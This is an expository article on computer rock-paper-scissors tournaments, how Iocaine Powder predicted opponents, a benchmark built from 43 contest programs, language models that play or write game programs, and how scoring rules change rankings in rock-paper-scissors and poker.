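The contest had two scoring formats. In the first, a program's score was its total winnings over all matches, so a large win counted for more than a small one. In the second, the lowest finishers dropped out in stages until only the strongest programs remained. The two formats can produce different winners even with only three programs. Suppose a bold program beats a weak one by 300 points but loses to a careful one by 20, and the careful program beats the weak one by 100. The bold program wins on total score, by 280 to 120, but once the weak program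 drops out, the careful one wins by 20.

In 1999, the same program came first under both formats. Boing Boing (2002) quotes a report that Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder won all 25 tournaments scored on total winnings and came first in all six sets of 25 in the "Best of the Best" event. Bédard-Couture and Kharma, in *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm*, write that the second event counted matches won, with no elimination, and treated any margin of up to 50 points as a tie. Two random players finish within 50 points of each other about 95% of the time, so the tie rule removes most of the luck.

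ICGA's *Roshambo*, a page kept by the International Computer Games Association, lists the overall placings:

| Place | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Iocaine Powder | Greenberg |
| 2 | Phasenbot | Meminator |
| 3 | MegaHAL | Iocaine Powder |
| 4 | RussRocker4 | Membot |
| 5 | Biopic | General Predictor |

RussRocker4 came fourth in 1999, although it lost to the strongest entrant by 519 points in McCracken and Bowling's data. One heavy defeat matters little when there are many weak opponents to beat. MegaHAL was a data-compression algorithm that Jason Hutchens had not designed for the game, but compression also depends on predicting the next symbol in a sequence.

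### How Iocaine Powder worked

Bozsolik's account of the program comes down to four steps, which it repeated every round:

1. Predict the opponent's next move by several simple methods. One picks the opponent's most frequent move so far. Another searches the match for earlier stretches that look like the last few rounds and picks the move that usually followed. A third guesses at random.
2. Turn each prediction into six possible replies, which differ in how far ahead they assume the opponent is thinking.
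3. Work out how well each reply would have done in past rounds.
4. Play the move recommended by the reply with the best record.

The first three replies start from a prediction of the opponent's move. For the other three, the program applies the same method from the opponent's point of view to predict its own move. The table shows all six replies when the predicted move is rock.

| Predicted player | Assumption about the opponent | Opponent's move | Reply |
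|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Plays as predicted | Rock | Paper |
| Opponent | Expects that paper | Scissors | Rock |
| Opponent | Expects that rock | Paper | Scissors |
| Iocaine Powder | Makes the same prediction and plays to beat it | Paper | Scissors |
| Iocaine Powder | Expects those scissors | Rock | Paper |
| Iocaine Powder | Expects that paper | Scissors | Rock |

Taking the reasoning further only repeats these moves, because the game has just three. If both predictions are rock, each move also appears twice among the six replies, so second-guessing alone gives no reason to prefer one move over another, and the choice has to be based on the past record.

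One of the weak programs, for example, always played to beat its opponent's most frequent move. Iocaine Powder can find the move that program predicts by counting its own past moves, and the fourth reply then beats the program's actual move every time. After a few rounds this reply has the best record, so Iocaine Powder keeps using it. If an opponent starts to out-predict every method, their records turn negative, which leaves the random guess with the best record, and Iocaine Powder falls back on uniform play.

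To detect changes in strategy sooner, Iocaine Powder also compared look-back periods, such as the last 1,000, 100 and 10 rounds, and used the one that would have produced the best choices over the whole match.

This closely resembles choosing among experts. Each combination of a prediction method and a reply is an expert that recommends a move, and the program scores every expert on the opponent's actual moves, including the experts it didn't follow. Eight prediction methods (frequencies, random guessing and history matching at six lengths) with six replies each make 48 experts. Hedge could run on the same 48 and would lose at most 88 points on average in a 1,000-round match against any opponent, because one of the experts plays uniformly.

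Iocaine Powder had no such guarantee. It followed the leading expert outright, which let it adapt faster than Hedge but made its moves easier to calculate. Bozsolik points out that the program did nothing to disguise its play, so a program written to beat it should succeed. Entrants in 2000 could try this because Egnor's source code was public. According to Bédard-Couture and Kharma, most of them borrowed from the design, and few improved on it. Greenberg, the winning program, used the same approach with more prediction methods.

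### A benchmark built from the old programs

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, turned 43 programs from these contests into a standard test. Competitors entered 25 of them, and the other 18 came from the organiser's own set. A player's first score is its average winnings per match against an opponent drawn at random from the 43. Its second score is its average loss to whichever of the 43 does best against it, a rough measure of exploitability. The combined score is the first minus the second.

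The second score understates the danger, because some mistakes may be ones that none of the 43 can exploit. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning programs to attack each of the 43 separately, the average worst loss rose from 316 points to 420.

| Player | Average winnings | Worst loss | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
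| Reinforcement learner trained on the 43 programs and a copy of itself | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Biopic | 196.4 | 36.7 | 159.7 |
| Language model (Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters) | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| No-regret rule with history-based experts | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Phasenbot | 232.3 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
| No-regret rule, separate copy for each last round | 168.0 | 48.4 | 119.6 |
| No-regret rule, separate copy for each last two rounds | 173.5 | 99.9 | 73.6 |
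| No-regret rule without history | 62.7 | 22.0 | 40.8 |
| Uniform play | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| Q-learning trained against a copy of itself, ten rounds of memory | −0.5 | 8.6 | −9.1 |

Uniform play's 9.3-point average loss is due to chance, because it is the worst of 43 noisy results. A learning agent's worst loss of about ten points is similar, so none of the programs could clearly beat it.

The no-regret rows show the downside of looking for more patterns. Lanctot and colleagues tried four no-regret rules, and the table gives the one with the best combined score in each setting. The best rule won 63 points per match without any history, and 168 with a separate copy for each of the nine possible pairs of moves in the previous round. Using the previous two rounds, with 81 copies, added only six more points and doubled the worst loss.

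The rule worked better with a short list of likely patterns. It could choose among the three moves and six simple experts, which copied either player's last move, played the move that beat it, or played the move that lost to it. This version won almost as much as the one with nine copies, and its worst loss was a third as large. The choice of patterns therefore mattered more than how much history the rule could distinguish.

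Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error over many matches, did badly when its only training partner was another learner of the same type. The safest of these agents played almost like the uniform player. Others were predictable, and the version of Q-learning that saw only the last round lost 995 points to the opponent it did worst against. Such training includes no weak opponents, so an agent has little chance to learn how to exploit them.

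Training against the 43 programs raised average winnings to about 220. Familiarity explains part of the gain, since agents trained on 33 of the programs won only 120 to 130 points per match from the other ten. The agent in the third row also spent part of its training against a copy of itself, a method inspired by restricted Nash responses, and this kept its worst loss small. Unlike Iocaine Powder, however, it had trained against its test opponents.

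The language model, Chinchilla, had no training on the task. In each round, it read the record of the match and predicted the opponent's next move, and a few lines of code played the move that would beat it. Chinchilla is now very old, but size already made a large difference. The smallest version, with 400 million parameters, had a combined score of −213.

### Language models that write the players

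A language model can also write a program to play instead of playing itself. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, since replaced by newer models, to write programs for the same benchmark. The method starts with one simple program. In each of 20 rounds, it finds an equilibrium mixture of the programs written so far, shows the model the code or a description of the programs in that mixture, asks for a new program that beats them, and adds it to the set. The model doesn't see the 43 test programs.

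| Method | Average winnings | Worst loss | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model revises a losing program up to ten times | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Evolutionary search over many versions | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Model writes without seeing any opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
| Language model that predicts every move (Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters) | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |

The evolutionary search was the most powerful way to improve a program, but the programs it produced won much less than those improved by simple revision. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak programs gradually disappear from the equilibrium mixture, so the search rewards programs for holding up against strong opponents but not for exploiting weak ones. In Billings's terms, the search pushed programs towards optimal play, while the benchmark mostly rewards maximal play.

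The best single program won 238.3 points per match, placing it between Iocaine Powder and Phasenbot. Its design resembles the 1999 one. It runs 32 prediction methods side by side and weights each one's vote by the fifth power of its recent score, so a method with twice the score has 32 times the influence. It also guesses how the opponent is predicting its moves and plays to beat the opponent's response. The resemblance is some evidence that the 1999 design suits the problem, but it is not an independent rediscovery, because the model's training data probably included descriptions of the old contests.

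Writing a program also takes far fewer model calls than asking a model for every move, which takes 1,000 calls per match. Once written, the program can play any number of matches without the model.

### Poker

Billings (2000) thought opponent modelling was "probably" essential for world-class play in both rock-paper-scissors and poker. Early poker results supported this. Vexbot placed first and Sparbot second in the poker event of the 2003 Computer Olympiad, according to ICGA's *Results Computer Olympiad*. Billings had designed both, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Darse Billings*. Vexbot built a model of its opponent during play, while Sparbot followed an approximate equilibrium strategy computed in advance. Equilibrium approximations were then rough enough for a program with a good opponent model to find their weaknesses.

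The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006, later used the same two kinds of scoring as the rock-paper-scissors contests. Its "total bankroll" events ranked programs by their total winnings. In its "instant run-off" events, the organisers repeatedly removed the program with the lowest winnings and recalculated the standings without its matches, until one program was left. The two rules produced different winners in two-player limit hold'em in 2009 and 2010. In 2009, MANZANA won the most money and GGValuta won the run-off. In 2010, PULPO won the most money and Rockhopper won the run-off. The University of Alberta's research group entered separate programs for the two formats.

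A player can do well on total winnings without relying on a single model of its opponent. In *Online Implicit Agent Modelling* (2013), Bard, Johanson and colleagues prepared a small set of robust responses to different opponents and let an online learning rule choose among them during a match. They showed that this player would have won the 2011 total-winnings event in two-player limit hold'em. Like Iocaine Powder, it judged its responses by how well they were doing, without having to work out exactly how the opponent played.

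The programs that later beat the best human players used little or no opponent modelling. In 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four leading specialists and won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). Each night, its developers' software extended the strategy to bet sizes that the humans had used that day, so that Libratus could respond soundly to them. It did not try to profit from the humans' habits. Pluribus won at six-player tables in 2019 with a strategy that didn't adapt to individual opponents either, although near-equilibrium play has no general guarantee with more than two players.

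These results can be read as showing that equilibrium play is enough, and against experts it certainly was, contrary to Billings's expectation. Poker favours equilibrium play more than rock-paper-scissors does, because many poker mistakes lose money even to an opponent who isn't trying to exploit them. Experts who make few large mistakes also have fewer weaknesses to model, and a few thousand hands are too few to identify them reliably.

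But the matches against humans showed only whether a program could win, not how much more it could have won by modelling its opponents. The extra winnings can be large against weak players, as they were for the best response to A60 in the 2007 poker experiments. Hennes and colleagues made a newer comparison in 100-hand matches of Leduc hold'em. The table gives average winnings per match.

| Player | Against a player who always calls | Against a player who always folds if possible | Against equilibrium play | Average |
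|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written programs from the evolutionary search | 110.3 | 42.0 | −4.4 | 49.3 |
| Equilibrium play | 62.1 | 57.4 | 0.0 | 39.8 |

Equilibrium play won a lot from both weak opponents, but it earned 48 less than the programs did against the one who always called. If every opponent is either that caller or an equilibrium player, the programs earn more on average once callers make up about 8% of the field. The ranking in the table depends on including the caller. Without the caller, equilibrium play averages 28.7 against the other two opponents, and the programs average 18.8.

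In October 2025, nine language models played no-limit hold'em cash games for several days at the online event PokerBattle.ai, and OpenAI's o3 finished with the largest profit. The event scored total winnings over only a few thousand hands, so the results don't reliably separate the leading models. They also don't show whether o3 won by playing close to equilibrium or by exploiting the others.

### How much depends on the field

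Before the 1999 contest, several people in the newsgroup argued that any program that isn't random has some weakness, so success would depend on meeting the right opponents. Billings replied that strong programs really are stronger and that the exact mix of entrants would have "little bearing on the outcome". David desJardins asked why, in that case, the organiser was adding weak programs for the others to beat.

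For the very best programs, the evidence favours Billings. Iocaine Powder won under both formats in 1999, came third in 2000 against programs whose authors could read its code, and ranks second among the 43 programs in the benchmark. Byron Knoll reopened the competition online in 2011, and when Bédard-Couture and Kharma reviewed it, a program very similar to Iocaine Powder was in second place.

Lower in the ranking, the order depends much more on the scoring method. Phasenbot won 36 more points per match than Biopic, but it lost 112 points to its worst opponent, while Biopic lost 37 to its own. Phasenbot therefore ranks ahead of Biopic on winnings but well behind it on the combined score. The combined score gives the result against the worst opponent as much weight as the average over all 43 opponents, and other weightings are possible.

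A program's ranking can also depend on which other programs enter. The online competition ranks programs by the share of matches they win, and authors can submit as many versions as they like. The top programs win close to 80% of their matches, according to *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, an essay by a former competitor. Suppose a program wins 75% of its matches in a field of 100, and someone then adds 100 copies of a program that always beats it. Its win rate falls to about 38%, although it plays as before. A win by one point also counts as much as a win by 900, so an author gains nothing by exploiting a weak opponent more fully once the match is safe.

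A few opponents can account for most of a player's total winnings. In Hennes and colleagues' results, Gemma 3 averaged 193 points per match over the 43 programs, but six of them supplied more than two thirds of its net winnings. These included the programs that always played rock, rotated through the moves in order, or played to beat the model's last move. Without those six, the average falls to 69. The model lost an average of 33 points per match against 18 of the other programs, including Greenberg and Iocaine Powder.

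Under total-winnings scoring, those losses hardly matter. The model won about 960 points from each of the six easiest opponents, so in a field containing only opponents like these and like the 18 it lost to, it would outscore uniform play even if just one opponent in 30 were easy. In an elimination event, the easy opponents would go out first, and if only the 18 remained, uniform play would finish ahead of the model.
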